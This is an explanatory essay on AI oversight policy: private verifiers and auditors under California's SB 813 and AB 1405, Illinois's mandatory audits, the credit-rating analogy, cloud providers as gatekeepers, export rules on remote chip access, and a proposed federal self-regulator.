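Even a law that applies to everyone depends on good information. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several civil society groups and researchers told EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties depend largely on developers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to be able to check claims about the computing power used in training and the results of safety tests. The AI Office could hire more technical staff to do this, or the EU could approve private organisations to do it.

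### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed this idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed AI rules, while self-regulation does not make companies answer to the public. Under their plan, the government decides what result it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve it. AI companies must buy the services of one of these regulators, but can choose which.

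Suppose a government decides that a model may give useful help in no more than 1 in 1,000 standard attempts to plan a cyberattack. One private regulator requires its clients to monitor conversations for signs of an attack. Another requires its clients to restrict the riskiest functions to customers with verified identities. Both methods meet the target, so the government licenses both regulators, and a developer can choose the cheaper or less intrusive one. If the first regulator's clients later exceed the limit, the government can suspend that regulator's licence, and its clients must find another.

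In this system, a developer needs no licence but can operate only with a licensed private regulator, like a hedge fund that can trade only through a licensed broker. Competition gives the private regulators a reason to invent better tests, which a government agency might be slow to do.

But competition could also reward leniency. A regulator that passes every model will attract clients unless the government notices and takes away its licence. The plan therefore works only if the government can judge the results, even if it does not know how to produce them. In this example, it would need its own reliable way to count successful attempts.

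### What went wrong with credit ratings

Hadfield and Clark cite the credit rating agencies, private companies that judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, as a warning. In 1975 the SEC began using the ratings of agencies it recognised to decide how much capital brokers needed. Other financial rules later also relied on the ratings. The ratings therefore had legal consequences, but the SEC had no clear power to supervise the agencies until Congress passed a law in 2006.

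Bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. A bank that bundled thousands of mortgages into a security could approach several agencies and hire the one that offered the best grade. A strict agency might lose the fee to a more lenient one, while investors bore most of the loss if the grade was wrong. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top grade in 2006.

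Fees do not explain all of the agencies' mistakes. Their statistical models also underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country at once, and better incentives would not have corrected a model that its users trusted. AI verifiers face a similar problem, because even an honest one may lack a test that reliably detects a dangerous ability.

### California's two approvals

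On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws on private checks of AI. SB 813 creates a category of auditor, the independent verification organisation, that the state recognises for its expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors. The Government Operations Agency, a state department, will run both schemes.

| | Verification organisation (SB 813) | Registered auditor (AB 1405) |
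|---|---|---|
| Is approval compulsory? | No | Yes, to audit compliance with California law |
| Main information it must provide | Its qualifications, tests and methods | Its business details, accreditations and audit procedures |
| State's deadline | Criteria and procedures by 1 January 2028 | Registry by 1 January 2029 |
| How it can lose approval | Suspension or termination | Removal after notice and a chance to respond |

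Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess the risks of a system "in operation", has enough qualified staff, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. The law does not define an acceptable level of risk, so two approved organisations could reach different conclusions about the same model.

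The agency must consider existing standards, including those of standards bodies and AI companies, when it writes its criteria. It could therefore borrow from the auditor qualifications that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. It must also set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology well, but they will be advising on how to choose their employers' examiners.

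AB 1405 covers audits of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with California law. An auditor might check, for example, whether a developer follows the safety framework it published under SB 53. From 2029 no one may offer or carry out such an audit without registering. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards where suitable ones exist. They must also explain any important gaps in the evidence or access they received.

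An embedded assessor who could not read internal messages or speak freely to staff would have to disclose those limits in a registered audit if the limits left such a gap. The rule makes it harder to present a restricted audit as complete, but it does not give the auditor more access.

### What a developer gains

Developers do not have to use a verification organisation or undergo an audit to build or sell AI in California. Those that choose to do so benefit mainly when someone sues over harm that an AI system caused, because an audit performed to a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

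Suppose criminals use a developer's model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues. The developer could show that an auditor had tested the model's cyber safeguards to such a standard six months earlier. The court could treat this as a sign of reasonable care, but still find the developer liable if, for example, the developer had removed a safeguard after the audit. The developer may get this benefit without hiring an approved verification organisation, because the clause refers to the standard and not to who performed the audit.

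An audit can also harm the company that pays for it. Under AB 1405, the report must describe each deficiency and, where appropriate, suggest a remedy. If the hospital obtained a report that warned about the weakness the criminals used, it could ask why the developer had ignored the warning. A developer with serious problems might therefore prefer not to have an audit, while the most careful developers have the least to fear from one. In the early Responsible Care programme, by contrast, a heavy polluter could gain most from joining.

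Customers and insurers could provide a stronger incentive by insisting on an audit. For example, a bank might require one before buying a model. California itself promises no such business, and its approval under either law is not an endorsement of the auditor or the models it examines.

### How a verifier loses approval

SB 813 lists six grounds that the agency's procedures for suspending or terminating approval must cover:

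- failure to follow appropriate standards
- serious misstatements in its application, audit reports or required disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair its independence
- inadequate records
- conduct that casts doubt on its integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity

The last ground matters because a verifier may hold a list of a model's weaknesses that an attacker could use. Each verifier must also send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods, funding and governance. It may redact details to protect trade secrets or security, but it must keep the originals for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe and justify what it removed.

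AB 1405 lets anyone report a registered auditor's misconduct. The agency may then investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors may not stop their employees from reporting violations or punish them for doing so. Auditors must also keep their evidence for ten years, so an investigator could re-examine an audit long after a model's release.

A licensed accountant can satisfy several of AB 1405's requirements by complying with the accounting profession's own standards. If the agency finds a violation, California's accountancy board, which can already discipline accountants, investigates.

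### California and the rating agencies' mistakes

The California laws address the most blatant conflicts of interest. A verification organisation may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, but neither the payment nor the amount may depend on the result. A registered auditor may not audit a system that it helped to design or run. This would rule out a practice of the rating agencies, which advised banks on how to structure securities and then rated them. An individual auditor may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, but AB 1405 does not prohibit such negotiations once the audit ends.

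The laws do less to address the pressure on verifiers to win repeat business. Suppose a verifier earns $3 million of its $5 million annual revenue from one developer. Its contract can guarantee payment for a failing report, but the developer can hire a more lenient verifier the next year, and the original verifier would lose 60 per cent of its revenue. Neither law requires developers to change auditors periodically or limits how much of an auditor's revenue may come from one client. The agency could add such limits when it writes its criteria, because it must consider whether financial relationships affect a verifier's judgment.

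Supervision is better than it was for the rating agencies before 2006, because California can question, suspend and remove the organisations it approves. But it may not know when to act. The annual reports cover a verifier's methods, not how many models it passed or whether those models later caused harm. Auditors must give their reports to the developer, but AB 1405 does not require them to send the state a copy or undergo routine inspections. A careless audit may stay hidden until an employee complains or someone sues.

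California has also left out two parts of Hadfield and Clark's plan. It sets no target that the state could use to compare verifiers' results, and it does not require developers to hire a verifier. A strict verifier must therefore compete with lenient ones and with the option of no audit. But a lenient audit is worth less than an inflated credit rating was, because no financial rule depends on the audit and a court can examine how the auditor reached its conclusion.

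### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

California avoided making audits mandatory, but Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, whether or not they expect it to help them in court. They will therefore need auditors before California has to open its registry.

California requires registration only for audits of compliance with its own laws, so an auditor would not need to register there to do Illinois audits. Many auditors will probably want clients in both states, and could use the same evidence for both if the standards are similar. Illinois developers must be audited, but they may look for a more lenient auditor. The quality of these audits will therefore depend on how carefully Illinois defines an independent auditor and whether anyone checks the auditors' work.

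## Cloud providers as a route to unlicensed AI developers

Illinois will make large developers hire an auditor, and California will approve some auditors, but developers don't need a licence that either state could withdraw. A regulator could have more control over developers through the companies that supply their computing power. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips. Many developers rent these from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and often sell access to the finished model through the same companies. A cloud company that refused to serve a developer could delay the developer's next model and cut it off from some of its customers, much as a broker can keep a hedge fund's order from reaching an exchange.

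Unlike a broker, a cloud company needs no licence to rent out computers, so a regulator cannot punish it by revoking one. A law that gave cloud companies duties would therefore need another way to punish neglect. To enforce duties to protect AI models from theft, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) suggested requiring registration or a licence to buy specialised AI chips.

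### Four roles for a cloud company

Heim and colleagues argued that cloud companies could help regulate AI developers in four ways, and assessed how feasible each was with 2024 technology.

| Role | What the cloud company would do | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Protect the buildings, hardware and networks that hold a model | Adequate against opportunistic thieves, but not against persistent experts |
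| Record keeping | Record who used how much computing power | High, since companies already keep such records for billing |
| Verification | Check a customer's identity and the type and size of its computing jobs | Likely for large jobs |
| Enforcement | Cut off a customer or a particular model | High for a customer, but not possible for a model without seeing the customer's code or data |

If a developer rents 30,000 chips for 100 days and each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the chips perform about 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations in total, just above California's threshold. The cloud company can estimate this total from the number of chips, the length of the rental and how busy the chips were, without opening the developer's files. If the developer claims to have trained several smaller models instead of one large one, the company can compare the claim with its records and report a mismatch.

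If the developer splits the work equally between two cloud companies, each sees only about 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations. A trader can hide from its brokers in the same way, by splitting its trades among them. Heim and colleagues therefore wanted cloud companies to report in a standard form, so that a regulator could combine the figures. In 2024, splitting a large training run was difficult because the chips had to be in one place. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes newer methods that need less communication between chips and can spread the work across distant sites.

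A cloud company can tell that a training run is large, but not whether the model is dangerous. According to Heim and colleagues, the company would need access to the developer's code and data to check what data the developer used or whether it ran a particular safety test. A broker can compare an order with a credit limit by itself, but a cloud company would need someone else, such as a self-regulator or an approved auditor, to test the model and issue a certificate for the company to check.

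### What providers can check once a model is in use

Training records show only part of what makes a model capable. A smaller model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts. In Ansari's example, one design needs 10²⁶ training operations to reach a capability, while another needs perhaps only 10²⁴ because it does more computation when someone uses it. The second model would fall far below California's threshold.

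Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict models while they are in use, based on what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon offer their customers. Fifteen rely on technology that at least one major provider already uses. For example, providers measure how much text each customer sends and receives, link requests to an account, limit the number of requests and suspend customers who break the rules. These tools already exist, mostly for billing and preventing abuse, so a regulator could require them without waiting for new technology. A second person independently rated how ready seven of the 20 mechanisms were, agreed with Ansari on five and differed by one step on the other two.

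Proving which model produced an answer is harder. A cryptographic proof could do this without revealing the model's weights, but it would take far too much computing for a frontier model. Providers also report capability test results without any independent guarantee that the results are correct. A regulator would have to trust the provider or inspect its systems.

These tools work best against ordinary users. One researcher, Ansari, judges 13 of the 20 adequate against a user with few resources, 6 against a moderately capable user and 3 against a user with a state's resources. Ansari judges none adequate against a state-level organisation that runs the model itself, because the organisation can turn off the filters and falsify the records.

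Google's cloud service already applies some of its own rules to models it did not build. It keeps the prompts and answers of certain models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, for 60 days, regardless of Anthropic's data retention policy. It also scans images that customers send to Anthropic's models for suspected child abuse material. A host can therefore add a safeguard that the developer cannot switch off. But Ansari warns that monitoring individual requests resembles surveillance of communications more than financial reporting, and that privacy law may not permit it in the detail a regulator would want.

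The study also compares how well the 20 mechanisms suit different kinds of organisation. Ansari rates ten as central tools for cloud platforms and marketplaces, seven for a national regulator, and only one for companies that regulate themselves voluntarily without an independent certifier. That one is access to a model's written reasoning, which a developer can offer without being legally required to. The comparison supports involving hosts, although it does not measure how much harm each mechanism would prevent.

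### The proposal to identify cloud customers

Since 2021, the US government has considered making cloud companies verify their customers' identities, as banks do. An executive order on malicious cyber activity raised the idea that year, and the Commerce Department asked for comments in September but did not propose a rule. President Biden's executive order on AI revived the idea in October 2023, according to Mayer Brown (2024), a law firm. The order told the department to make American cloud companies ensure that their foreign resellers verified foreign users' identities. It also authorised the department to require reports when a foreign user trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

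The department published a proposal on 29 January 2024. Blank Rome, another law firm, describes three main parts. American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would need a written programme for identifying customers. They would also have to report foreign customers that they knew were training large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The department could also prohibit or restrict cloud access for certain foreign people or countries.

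The proposal's reporting duty covered only foreign customers, so a developer in San Francisco could have trained the same model without its cloud company reporting it. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to domestic customers that used enough computing power to train a frontier model.

The Commerce Department does not appear to have finalised the proposal. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* still treated it as pending in 2026, but this is weak evidence because it is a blog post by an identity-checking company. The proposal's legal basis has also narrowed. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* says that it relied on both the 2021 and the 2023 orders. President Trump has revoked the 2023 order.

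### Customer checks through chip exports

The government has since used its control over chip exports to impose customer checks. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register on sales of certain advanced chips to China requires the final recipient to check its customers and prevent unauthorised remote use.

A much broader rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security took effect on 19 November 2026. The bureau wants to stop companies from avoiding chip export restrictions by renting the same chips in a third country (BIS (2026)). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips abroad if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.

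The limit is 12 million points of "total processing performance", the government's measure of chip power. Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the limit. Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting chips between sites that share work, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Suppose a data centre in Norway plans to rent 800 H100 chips to a local start-up, which will use them to train a model for a Chinese company. The rule applies even though the direct customer is Norwegian, because the model is for a company in a restricted country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as looking through the direct customer. The chip supplier must ask the data centre whom it serves, and the data centre must find out whom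 the start-up serves. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes a refusal to answer as a warning sign. If the data centre does not provide enough information, the government can presume that the supplier knew about the prohibited use.

This is a gatekeeper duty backed by a licence for the chips, not for the cloud company's business. It also reaches data centres outside the United States. But the rule applies based on where a customer has its headquarters, so it covers a Chinese developer that has passed a safety test and lets an American developer rent the same chips without taking one.

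The rule's legal basis is uncertain. The bureau had previously advised that export rules did not cover providing computing power, because the provider sends the customer no chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, and that Congress has not passed it. A court that read the existing law narrowly could strike down part of the rule, as a Texas court struck down the SEC's attempt to make more traders register as dealers.

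### Thomas's rules for foreign and open-weight models

Mark Thomas's July plan for a federally supervised AI self-regulator would give cloud companies safety duties and make them pay for the system through a levy. The statute would set a minimum and a maximum rate, as a percentage of spending on computing. If customers spent $100 billion a year, a levy of 0.1 per cent would raise $100 million, enough for a hundred engineers at the salaries Thomas assumes. Foreign developers and companies that run open-weight models on American computers would also pay, through higher prices. A developer with its own data centres doesn't rent computing, so Congress would need another way to calculate its share.

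Thomas would prohibit American cloud companies, resellers and other businesses from providing access to foreign models with secret weights until the self-regulator had certified the version offered in the United States. The developer would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them. Thomas's reasons are that foreign nationals cannot get the security clearances needed for some cyber and biological tests, and that Congress would not let a Chinese company vote on American rules.

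The same exclusion would apply to companies from friendly countries. Cohere, a Canadian developer, would need approval under rules that its American competitors had helped to write. The independent board majority that Thomas proposes would reduce the risk of unfair treatment, and so would appeals to the supervisor and the courts. For the long run, he supports Google's suggestion that countries test their own developers' models and recognise one another's approvals.

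A ban on hosting would not stop people from using the developer's own website. Thomas accepts this because businesses account for most use of foreign models and much of the risk, and they are easier to regulate than individuals. A statutory ban would also spare cloud companies the antitrust risk of organising a boycott themselves.

The developer of an open-weight model may have no reason to apply for a certificate, because it has already given the model away and might earn nothing from American users. Thomas would instead make the companies that deploy such models responsible for compliance. The supervisor, not the self-regulator, could keep a registry of models that had passed its tests, and public money would pay for the first test so that each company did not have to repeat it. If a model failed, someone who wanted to use it could propose a fix and pay for another test.

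A business could deploy only a registered model, and would have to declare, under threat of a penalty, that it had not fine-tuned the model in a way that weakened its safeguards or made it more dangerous. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can make a model stop refusing harmful requests. A hospital that fine-tuned a registered model on medical records might cause this by accident, so it would need to run new safety tests afterward to make the declaration honestly. Most small companies could not run such tests themselves.

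The cloud company could help check the declaration if it ran the model for the hospital, because it could compare the model with the registered version. If the hospital only rented the computers, the cloud company would have to look at the hospital's files. Even a confirmed change would not show that the new version was more dangerous.

### What a refusal would cost a developer

An example with invented numbers shows when pressure through hosts would work. Suppose cloud companies need a licence and can lose it for serving a developer that breaks the safety rules. A developer that cares only about profit complies if

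C < p × s × R

where C is the yearly cost of compliance, R is the developer's yearly profit, s is the share of that profit it earns through licensed hosts, and p is the chance that the hosts refuse to serve a developer that does not comply. The right-hand side is the profit the developer can expect to lose.

| | Sells mainly through hosts | Sells mainly on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit, R | $100 million | $100 million |
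| Share earned through licensed hosts, s | 0.7 | 0.05 |
| Chance of refusal, p | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Expected loss, p × s × R | $63 million | $4.5 million |
| Cost of compliance, C | $20 million | $20 million |
| Does it comply? | Yes | No |

With these figures, a developer complies only if it earns more than about 22 per cent of its profit through licensed hosts. Raising p from 0.9 to 1 would hardly affect the developer that sells on its own, because that developer would still risk only $5 million.

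The calculation assumes that developers lose all refused customers. If the first developer could persuade 80 per cent of them to buy directly from its website, its expected loss would fall from $63 million to $12.6 million, and it would no longer comply.

An unlicensed developer could also look for a less careful host. Suppose each host has a 0.9 chance of refusing, independently of the others, and customers can easily move to any host that accepts the developer. The chance that all refuse is 0.9 with one host, 0.59 with five and 0.28 with twelve. With twelve hosts, the developer's expected loss is about $19.8 million, just below the cost of compliance. A single list of approved models that every host must follow would largely solve this problem, as registration does in US futures markets.

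Even the second developer might comply if it had to pay the cost only once. If compliance cost $20 million and the hosts' refusals lasted five years, its expected loss from the refusals would be $22.5 million, more than the cost of complying. It would have much more to lose if it also rented its training computers, because hosts could refuse to rent them for its next model. That would threaten its future profit from every customer, including those who buy directly.

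### Developers that can avoid the hosts

Some developers own their data centres. Heim and colleagues would give them the same duties as cloud providers, so that Meta, for example, could not avoid these duties by calling its computing internal. But one part of the company would then be checking another. A regulator would need its own inspectors, or an outside auditor with access to the computing records, to get the independence that a separate cloud company provides.

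Open-weight models are harder to control because, as Ansari notes, nobody monitors a model that someone has downloaded and runs on a private computer. Even if someone has trained the refusals out of a model, a host can still apply filters, limit accounts and suspend customers, but it can't do so when the model runs elsewhere. Thomas's registry would therefore cover businesses that use open-weight models openly, but it would do little about a criminal with a copy of the weights. The only remaining physical control is over the chips, and smaller models can run on ordinary consumer hardware.

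A developer could also rent computers abroad. Heim and colleagues warned that developers might move to countries with weaker rules unless several governments adopted the same ones. The November export rule shows that the United States can impose conditions on foreign data centres that want American chips. The country has no similar power over data centres that use chips outside its jurisdiction, and each new condition on American chips gives foreign buyers another reason to look for alternatives.

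Even if a developer rents all its computing power, a cloud company would struggle to enforce Thomas's rule that models must pass safety tests, including for internal use before release. The company could probably tell that the developer was running a large model, but not which one. The developer could claim to be serving customers with an approved model while its engineers used an untested one. The cloud company could demand a certificate before every large job, but it would still have to trust the developer's description of the job.

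Many cloud companies also have a financial interest in the developers they would have to police. Google is both a cloud company and a developer. By 2024 OpenAI had a close partnership with Microsoft, and Anthropic had similar ties to Amazon and Google. According to Heim and colleagues, competition authorities in the United States and Britain were examining such links. Like a broker that refuses a client, a cloud company that refused a developer would lose income, and if it had invested in that developer, it could also reduce the value of its investment.

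The same interest could make a cloud company too strict with its partner's rivals. The company could delay a competitor's training run while investigating a minor discrepancy, or use its records to estimate when the competitor's next model would be ready. Heim and colleagues expected their proposal to have a limited effect on competition because it covered only the largest customers, but those are the customers most likely to compete with the cloud companies' own models. The risk would be smaller if an outside body decided which models to approve, cloud companies only checked that body's list, and a refused developer could appeal quickly to the public supervisor.
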